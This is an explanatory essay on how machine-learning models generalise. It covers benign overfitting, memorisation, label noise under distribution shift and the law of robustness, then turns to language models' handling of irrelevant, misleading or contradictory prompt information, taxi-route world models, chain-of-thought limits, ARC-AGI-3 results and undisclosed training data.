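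Feldman calculated how much a learner's error increases when it doesn't fit the training data exactly. The calculation assumes 50,000 training cases drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the i-th most common kind occurring in proportion to 1/i. About 17% of the training cases are then the only one of their kind, and failing to fit one of them raises the expected error by about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training cases. With ten classes, a learner that guesses on these cases gets nine tenths of them wrong, so its error is about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

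The argument extends to some wrong labels. If a case is the only example of its kind and its label is probably right, the learner should memorise it, even though this will sometimes mean memorising a mistake. But if a mislabelled case belongs to a common kind, the other examples indicate the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Memorisation still does not replace robustness to new inputs, because a memorised label helps only if the classifier applies it to other cases of the same kind. Feldman has to assume that it does, which is a version of the premise that similar inputs share a label. As evidence, he cites training methods with strong privacy guarantees, which cannot memorise individual labels. Models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy guarantees.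 But these methods also add noise, which could lower accuracy in other ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further theoretical support but states that it is unclear whether the results apply to more typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorised rare cases can also help with new combinations of features.

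### From harmless to harmful

Benign overfitting depends on the effects of many small weights cancelling on new cases, and a shift can stop them from cancelling. Suppose a linear classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of its score. The signal contributes +1 or −1 to the score, matching the label. The 100 independent nuisance features, each with mean 0, variance 1 and weight 0.05, add noise with standard deviation 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. The signal is twice that size, so the classifier is right about 97.7% of the time.

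If the mean of every nuisance feature falls by 0.3, less than a third of its standard deviation, all scores fall by 100 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5. The average score for cases labelled +1 drops from 1 to −0.5, and accuracy on them falls to about 16%. Cases labelled −1 become easier, so overall accuracy is about 58% if the classes are equally common. Shifts of 0.3 in random directions would mostly cancel, as they did for the classifier with 10,000 weak features.

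The earlier example of benign overfitting is even more fragile. Moving each of the 100,000 weak features by a tenth of its standard deviation, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, changes the prediction by about 2.5. This is more than twice the typical contribution of the signal.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) gives conditions under which the overfitting stays harmless. If a shift affects only the weak directions, it is enough, roughly, for their overall magnitude to be no larger in the new source than in the old one. The coordinated shift violates this condition because all its small movements add up along one direction, where the mean square of the data rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1.

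### Noisy labels and the wrong line

The worked examples assume the worst direction of shift. Sanyal and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with real photographs. They used the satellite image collection in which Miller and colleagues had found that shifted accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy. They kept five kinds of object, such as military facilities, and selected training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of label and world region, which made region a spurious feature. They also gave each training image a 50% chance of a noisy label. The shifted test images came from later years and did not follow the pairing.

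They trained about 400 networks of different designs, widths and training settings, and compared the two accuracies across them.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Exact | Negative |
| Clean | Exact | Positive |
| Noisy | Short of exact | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

When labels were noisy but not linked to region, the correlation almost disappeared. The negative correlation therefore appeared only when noise, a spurious feature and an exact fit were combined. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the correlation was positive at low levels of label noise and negative at high levels.

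The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of an exact fit, because the networks that did not fit the data exactly were often also smaller or trained with stronger penalties. The label noise was also high, at 50%. Still, the pattern makes sense. A wrong label contradicts the signal features, so a network can fit it only by using something else about the image.

Sanyal and colleagues also proved a theorem for linear classifiers. It covers shifts that change only nuisance features, by independent random amounts whose spread is at most σ, and it has three conditions:

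- Every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of size between τ and M.
- On average, weighted by the size of the weights, the shift moves these features against their weights by at least γ.
- Before the shift, the scores of cases classified as +1 are at most C, and C is no more than τγm, where m is the number of nuisance features in use.

The classifier then changes its answer on such a case with probability at least 1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)²/(2σ²M²)). In the example with 100 nuisance features, τ = M = 0.05 and γ = 0.3, so τγm is 1.5. For a case with a score of 1 and a shift with σ = 0.3, the probability is at least 99.6%. The theorem holds regardless of how the classifier got its nuisance weights. A separate result shows that, for the minimum-norm fit, fitting randomly flipped labels forces at least one nuisance weight to be large.

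In a simulation with 299 nuisance features and 20% label noise, more data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. With clean labels, it raised both. This is limited evidence against larger data sets, because Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift separately for each trained classifier, against that classifier's own weights. When they turned the shift away from that direction, the negative relation between the two accuracies gradually became positive. There is no particular reason to expect a new scanner or hospital to shift the data against a classifier's nuisance weights, though a broken spurious correlation can have that effect.

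Later work seems to have built on the finding more than retested it. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), for instance, cites it as motivation for a training method meant to handle noisy labels and changed conditions together. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related problem in detecting unknown classes. Among networks trained on noisy labels, the more accurate ones tended to detect unknown classes better (correlation about 0.71), but higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection. Detectors based on the networks' scores confused many misclassified inputs from known classes with unknown ones, as in Krumpl and colleagues' study.

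### The law of robustness

If wrong labels are present and a network fits them anyway, the size of the network limits how smoothly it can do so. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of distance between inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy cases with d features more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least about

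√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on how close the fit is. About n parameters are enough to fit n cases somehow, but a smooth fit, with L around 1, needs about nd.

The theorem requires some noise in the labels, parameters of limited size, and a property of the inputs called isoperimetry. Under isoperimetry, any smooth function of a high-dimensional input takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Normal distributions and evenly spread points on a sphere have this property.

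To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot take both values often, so one of them has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit the data, the function must take this rare value on roughly half of the n cases, which has probability about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) clearly different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the bound.

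For the 60,000 MNIST images with 784 pixels each, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant L of about 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters, and 1 for a model with 47 million. Digits probably vary in far fewer than 784 ways, so Bubeck and Sellke use between 15 and 150 dimensions, which gives a requirement of one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. By the same reasoning, robust ImageNet networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest networks trained for robustness had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on altered test images, whereas the theorem concerns the training error and the Lipschitz constant.

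Size is also only a necessary condition. The proof that nd parameters suffice uses a function that stores all the training cases and places a smooth bump of the right height around each one. Its output is 0 at any point farther than 1 from every training case, which in high dimensions includes almost all new cases. An exact and smooth fit can therefore be useless on new inputs.

Bubeck and Sellke point out that a learner can avoid the theorem's requirement by stopping training at the noise level, so that it does not fit the noise, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the requirement if the small one still fits the noise.

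Others have since relaxed the assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers any inputs from a bounded region, but its lower limit on L grows only as n^(1/d). For 60,000 training examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in 784, so without isoperimetry the limit is of little use for high-dimensional data.

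### Classifiers and robust generalisation

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier because the classifier's answer jumps from one class to another. The scores behind the answer change gradually, but multiplying them all by ten makes their Lipschitz constant ten times as large without changing any answers. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore used the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer, which they call class stability.

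If a classifier's training error is below the noise level, its class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, is at most about √(p/(nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger. Here p is the number of parameters, n the number of training examples and d the input dimension. This result assumes isoperimetry and that even the best available classifier makes some errors. If typical inputs have length 1, then with 784 dimensions and p close to n, the average distance is at most around 0.04, ignoring constants. With about nd parameters, the bound no longer rules out distances around 1. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable, and more stable networks had higher test accuracy.

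Class stability is an average, so a classifier can score well on it even if many inputs lie close to a decision boundary, where adversarial examples are easy to find. Von Berg and colleagues also give no bound on accuracy after a distribution shift.

Bubeck and Sellke had left open how their law relates to errors on altered new cases. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up this question for functions that predict a number, with the worst change to each input limited to a length ρ. They prove that the robust error is higher on new cases than on training cases by at least

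σ² − (√(training error) + Lρ)²,

whenever this is positive. If the noise variance σ² is 0.25, the fit is exact, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. Most of that gap has nothing to do with altered inputs. Fresh noise is unpredictable, so an exact fit has a gap of at least 0.25 when ρ is 0.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower limit on L. Over all functions of a given smoothness, this limit grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as without altered inputs. Among functions with low error, the limit also depends on ρ. These are again necessary conditions, so they do not show that a large, smooth network will have low robust error on new cases.

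### What the fit itself contributes

Clean labels would remove most of the problem in the linear example, because the signal feature alone would fit every training case and an exact fit would not require any weight on the nuisance features. Consistent with this, the networks that Sanyal and colleagues fitted exactly to clean labels showed the usual positive relation between the two accuracies. A learner may still give weight to a spurious feature, as the cow classifier does with grass, but it can do so without fitting its data exactly.

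Wrong labels force a model that fits the training data exactly to use nuisance features. When there are many such features, their contributions cancel on data from the original source, so the effect is harmless there, but there are also many ways for a shift in the data to make them add up. A small model can fit the noise in the labels only if its output changes abruptly. A larger model can fit it more smoothly, although the law of robustness doesn't guarantee that training will find such a fit.

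Stopping training before the model fits the noise avoids these problems, but the looser fit can also miss rare, correctly labelled examples. If an image labelled 7 has an unusual crossbar and appears only once in the training data, the learner can't distinguish a rare style of 7 from a mislabelled 4. Leaving the example unfitted to avoid learning a wrong label can therefore also prevent the model from learning the rare style.

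## Language models and information missing from their training

The digit reader can learn a rare style of 7 only from its training images. A language model can also get information from its prompt, the text a user gives it, which can state facts missing from its training data. To cope with novel inputs, a language model often has to use this new information, whereas the digit reader mostly has to ignore what is new.

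### Next-word prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, software picks a probable next token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next.

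A language model needs facts from other documents to predict some words. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of Hungary is", which a trained model will probably continue with "Budapest".

Predicting other words requires facts from the same document. Suppose a story introduces Marta's new dog, Biscuit, and a page later Marta calls the dog by name. If one dog in 10,000 has that name, a network that relies only on what it learned from other documents gives it a probability of 0.0001, for a loss of 9.2. A network that uses the earlier mention and gives the name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. Most documents introduce their own names, numbers and events, so using earlier text in this way repeatedly lowers the loss during training.

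### In-context learning

In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt to make predictions, without any change to the network's weights. In training, the network learns a procedure for using such information, and it can apply that procedure to facts that were not in the training data. It can also learn tasks from the prompt. If a prompt pairs "cat" with "tac" and "dog" with "god", a capable model will pair "bird" with "drib".

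The argument that useful patterns must tolerate new information is more persuasive for language models than for digit readers, because new documents from the training source nearly always contain facts that the old ones lacked. A language model can't predict those documents well without using the new information. The argument still needs an extra premise, in this case that later parts of a document depend on earlier parts in much the same ways across documents.

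But the procedure also comes from training data, so it may rely on spurious features. It may fail when a prompt contains something irrelevant or false, or describes a situation unlike those in the training text.

### Irrelevant additions

GSM8K is a popular collection of grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. For a harder test, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models tested subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

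| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models. Most of the 25 models did somewhat better on the original questions than on the new versions, possibly because some of the originals were in their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that these differences are not statistically significant under a test that some critics prefer. Adding irrelevant statements lowered scores much more, by 15 to 63 points for the models in the table. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant statement, hardly helped.

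They concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally, and suggested that this data contained only problems in which all the information is needed. If so, the rule that every number in the question belongs in the calculation is a spurious feature, because it predicts the right calculation for ordinary exercises but not for the kiwi question.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their GSM-NoOp questions, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about as much accuracy on them as models had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added statement was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. Accuracy on these fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within sampling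 error.

On this view, the models had some reason to use the extra information. Someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may mean that they don't count, because people rarely put pointless details in a maths problem. GPT-4o was in both studies, so newer training can't explain its small drop in accuracy on the 117 questions.

The replication used 117 questions and accuracy was near 95%, so sampling error is about four points either way. The result therefore rules out a 30-point drop but not a three-point one. The selection may also be partly circular, because statements that one language model easily recognises as irrelevant are probably easy for other language models to ignore. A second model that judged the same statements accepted 36% of them instead of 12%, but the drop on that larger selection was also indistinguishable from zero.

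Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the failure inside Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. They found that the network first discards the names and the story, then selects the operations, inserts the numbers and calculates the result. Irrelevant statements disrupt the selection of operations. The researchers corrected about half of the failures by adjusting a single number that controls the attention components involved. The network therefore does more than copy a similar solution, but its procedure can still select the wrong operation. This result fits both explanations, because a model that had good reason to subtract the small kiwis would also change its choice of operations.

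### Longer and more misleading distractions

Some small models can ignore a lot of irrelevant material when strict logic determines what is relevant. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on a four-step deduction with irrelevant rules added. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B made no errors with 128 extra rules, but the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64.

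Realistic distractions can be harder for models to handle. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of material to the questions in 11 test sets: a random document, a random chat history, or a passage written to resemble the task without helping to solve it. The table gives some results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Misleading passage |
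|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME25) | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Questions about several documents (Musique) | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| Retail tasks with software tools (TauBench) | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |

Misleading passages lower scores most on tasks where the answer has to come from documents, and they hardly affect competition maths, where the problem contains everything needed. This suggests that the model has more trouble choosing between possible sources than handling extra text. Lee and colleagues report that misleading passages lower the average score by 38.3%, using a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. With an ordinary mean, the drop is 29%, from 80.2% to 57.0%.

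Distractions also affect reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. When *DAGGER* (2026) added distractions to Bengali maths problems, these models lost between 14 and 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary ones.

Sometimes a model should use knowledge that the question leaves out. Someone who cuts four 2.5-metre planks into 1-metre planks gets eight, not ten, because the half-metre offcuts don't join up. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that GPT-5 and o3 gave acceptable answers to about 98% of standard word problems but only about 80% of problems where the real-world context matters. When a problem made no sense and refusing would have been best, o3 simply calculated an answer 29% of the time.

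### Statements that contradict training

A prompt can also contradict what a model has learned. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that "Argentina are the world champions" was true of men's football from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before that final can correctly name the new champions only if the prompt reports the result and the model uses it. But a prompt may contain false statements, sometimes planted to mislead, and then the model should rely on what it learned in training.

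Bayes' rule shows that whether a predictor should follow a statement in the prompt depends on how probable the statement was beforehand. Suppose there is a 10% prior chance that Spain has become football champion since training ended, and that prompts make such a claim half the time when it is true and 1% of the time when it is false. The claim is then true with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. If the prompt says instead that London is the capital of Poland, and the prior chance is one in a million, the same calculation gives about 0.005%. A predictor should therefore accept the first claim and reject the second, rather than always or never following the prompt.

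The current date is an extreme case. People use a model only after its training has ended, so the true date is always later than any date its training text treats as the present. A model that judged a stated date by how often its training text presents it as current would always reject the true date. Most facts don't change this way, so how much a model should trust a prompt also depends on how quickly the stated fact goes out of date.

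Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", covering 218 countries. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time, and larger models did so more often. Some small models had no memorised answer to give, so following the prompt is not always a sign of good in-context learning. Even when the prompt did not contradict the facts, several of these small models could not say who wrote any of the books in the test.

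The results also depended heavily on irrelevant details. Rewording the question changed how often one model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80). Inserting about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question made Pythia-2.8B, an older model, repeat the false capital 93% of the time instead of 29%. The same passage had the opposite effect in some other models. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between prompt and memory is not a stable property of a model.

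Earlier studies disagreed about how often models keep their trained answer when a text contradicts it. One found that models kept their answer 47% of the time, and another that they followed the text 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributed the disagreement to differences in the texts and tested newer models on 450 facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a false statement 99.1% of the time when the statement came just before the question, and 85.1% of the time when the model had already given its own answer before receiving the statement. The rates for GPT-5.5 were nearly the same, at 98.4% and 84.0%. All five models in the study resisted more when the fact was well known, which is appropriate under Bayes' rule if models are most likely to be right about well-known facts.

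Instructions made an even larger difference. Models told to rely only on the document nearly always did. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The original prompts were therefore probably ambiguous, like the kiwi questions. A user who states a fact and then asks about it may want that fact repeated.

These experiments show that current models can use information that contradicts their training. They don't show whether the models use it with good judgement, because nearly all the contradicting statements were false. A program that copied every statement would follow the prompt 100% of the time. Testing judgement would require mixing false statements with true reports of recent events and checking whether the model treats the two differently.

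### Taxi routes with detours

So far, the new information has been in the prompt. A model may also have to act in a situation that its training data never included, and people can test this most cleanly when they know exactly what the training data were. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan without giving them a map. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn, as a language model predicts the next word.

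At each turn, with a fixed probability, they then replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. The table gives the share of rides that still reached the destination by a legal route, for two networks trained on different kinds of route.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
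| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes is almost perfect until it is forced off its route. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, a route of 40 turns has a 33% chance of at least one. The network fails on 31% of rides, so most rides with a detour would fail. A driver with an accurate map would still complete them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, notes that testing only the next step makes such failures hard to detect.

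The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, presumably because its training data made most of them less novel. A detour often leaves a taxi somewhere that no sensible shortest route would pass through, but a random walk may well have passed through it. Even this network failed on a quarter of the rides when three quarters of its turns were replaced with random ones, and on about half when the replacement was always the legal turn it rated least likely.

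*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studied such failures by examining the network's internal workings. At each step, there was a 75% chance that the taxi would be forced to take the least likely legal turn from which it could still reach its destination. The network reached the destination on 63.6% of rides and made an illegal move on 25.6%. It kept an internal record of the taxi's position, which a single forced turn did not immediately disrupt. After many forced turns, the ride became long and unlike anything in training, and the network updated the record more weakly. When the researchers corrected the position inside the network, it recovered. This suggests that the network had learned something like a map but had trouble tracking the taxi's position on it under unusual conditions.

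### Chain-of-thought outside the training distribution

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. If it could combine familiar steps in new ways, as a person can, it could reason beyond its training data. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this by training language models from scratch in an artificial environment, so that they could control how far each test differed from the training data in task, reasoning length and format. They found that the reasoning broke down outside the training distribution, and called it a "brittle mirage".

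The experiment shows that writing out steps does not by itself make up for missing training data. It is weaker evidence about commercial models because they are trained on a far wider range of tasks, lengths and formats. Training on a wider range may produce a more general procedure, as the random walks did for the taxi network, or it may only mean that fewer tests fall outside the training distribution.

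Mirzadeh and colleagues got mixed results when they made their maths problems harder by adding one or two necessary conditions, such as a second price cut for a long phone call. Training a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition improved its results on other problems of that kind but worsened them on problems with two, which is the pattern Zhao and colleagues describe. But o1-preview, which was built to reason at length, scored 92.7% with no extra conditions, 95.4% with one and 94.0% with two. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 91.7% with none to 72.4% with two.

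### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive environments, similar to video games, that come without instructions. A player has to explore each environment to find out how it works and what the goal is, and then carry out a plan (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions a player needs on first exposure with the number a person needs, so a player that wins after a lot of trial and error gets a low score.

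People can solve all the environments. The best AI model scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

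The 37-point difference between the two harnesses seems to reflect how well the model can use information from its own exploration. A long game produces more text than a model can easily use, so only some of it can be kept. A model that learns a game's rules by playing loses most of what it has learned if it loses that record. The higher score is therefore still relevant to the use of new information, but it reflects the model and the software together. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models from different companies.

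Scores rose substantially on both harnesses, but they also depend on the number of actions the model takes, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean the model solved 62.7% of the games. Some of the improvement may come from exploring more efficiently in games that earlier models could also have finished.

### Undisclosed training data

Interpreting any of these results as evidence of generalisation requires knowing what was new to the model. Companies generally don't publish the training data of their leading models, which causes three problems.

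First, a test may contain near-duplicates of problems in the training data. Suppose a model solves all of the near-duplicates but only 60% of new problems. If near-duplicates make up 75% of the test, the model scores 90%, the same as a model that solves 90% of problems whether or not they are new. Changing the names and numbers in the test problems exposes memorised answers, but a model that has memorised how to solve each type of problem can still score well.

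Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that training on maths problems with strong distractions improved results on similar problems and on problems outside the training distribution. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions despite distractions, and its average score with misleading passages rose from 24.6% to 31.5%. Adding a reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4%. A newer model's success on kiwi problems could therefore come from practice with similar distractions. The ability would still be real, but it would be weak evidence that the model can handle other kinds of distraction.

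A model can't have memorised the questions in a private test set if nobody outside the testing organisation has seen them. But a developer who knows the test's format can still create thousands of similar questions or games to train the model on. Testing a commercial model also involves sending the private questions to its company's servers, so their privacy depends partly on how the company handles the data.

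These problems affect some tests less. An event after training ended cannot have been in the training data, so a correct answer about it must come from the prompt or a guess. Similarly, no model learned from ordinary text that London is the capital of Poland. The researchers knew all the training data for the taxi networks and for the models that Zhao and colleagues trained, but these small systems may not behave like large ones.

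### Wide coverage or something more

One view is that language models succeed by learning the simplest patterns that fit their training data, which are so varied that most requests resemble something in them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest a version of this view, in which models reproduce reasoning steps from training. The sudden failure of the taxi network after a detour supports it, as does the first round of ARC-AGI-3, in which models that did well on many other tests scored almost nothing. On this view, newer models do better mainly because their developers have filled more gaps in the training data, much as memorising rare cases helps a classifier with other cases of the same kind.

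*Just Ask for Generalization*, a 2021 blog post, also emphasises coverage but is more optimistic. It argues that large amounts of diverse data matter more for generalisation than clever model design. It gives the example of an image generator that drew a banana performing stand-up comedy. The author believed that no such picture was in the training data but added "I think", which illustrates the problem of undisclosed data.

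The opposing position is that coverage alone cannot explain rising scores on private tasks designed to be unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to discover the rules of each game by playing it, so a stored solution to another game is of limited use. A model that discovers the rules efficiently must have some general procedure for exploring, forming guesses and testing them, even if it learned that procedure from many examples.

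The two positions differ less than they seem to. The simplest pattern that fits a million documents, each with its own names, may well be a procedure for looking up names in the text. Wide coverage can therefore produce a general procedure, and calling that procedure "pattern matching" doesn't tell us how far it generalises. If "coverage" includes every procedure a model could have learned from examples, no test result could count against the first position.

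The positions predict different results on the next unfamiliar test. If models mainly depend on practice with similar tasks, they should score poorly when a new kind of test appears and improve once developers can train for it. If they have acquired a general ability to learn in new situations, later models should do well on a new kind of test as soon as it appears. Models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first, as the first position predicts, but the models of March 2026 were much weaker than those of September. The later rise in scores fits either position as long as nobody outside the companies knows how much the newer models practised on similar games.
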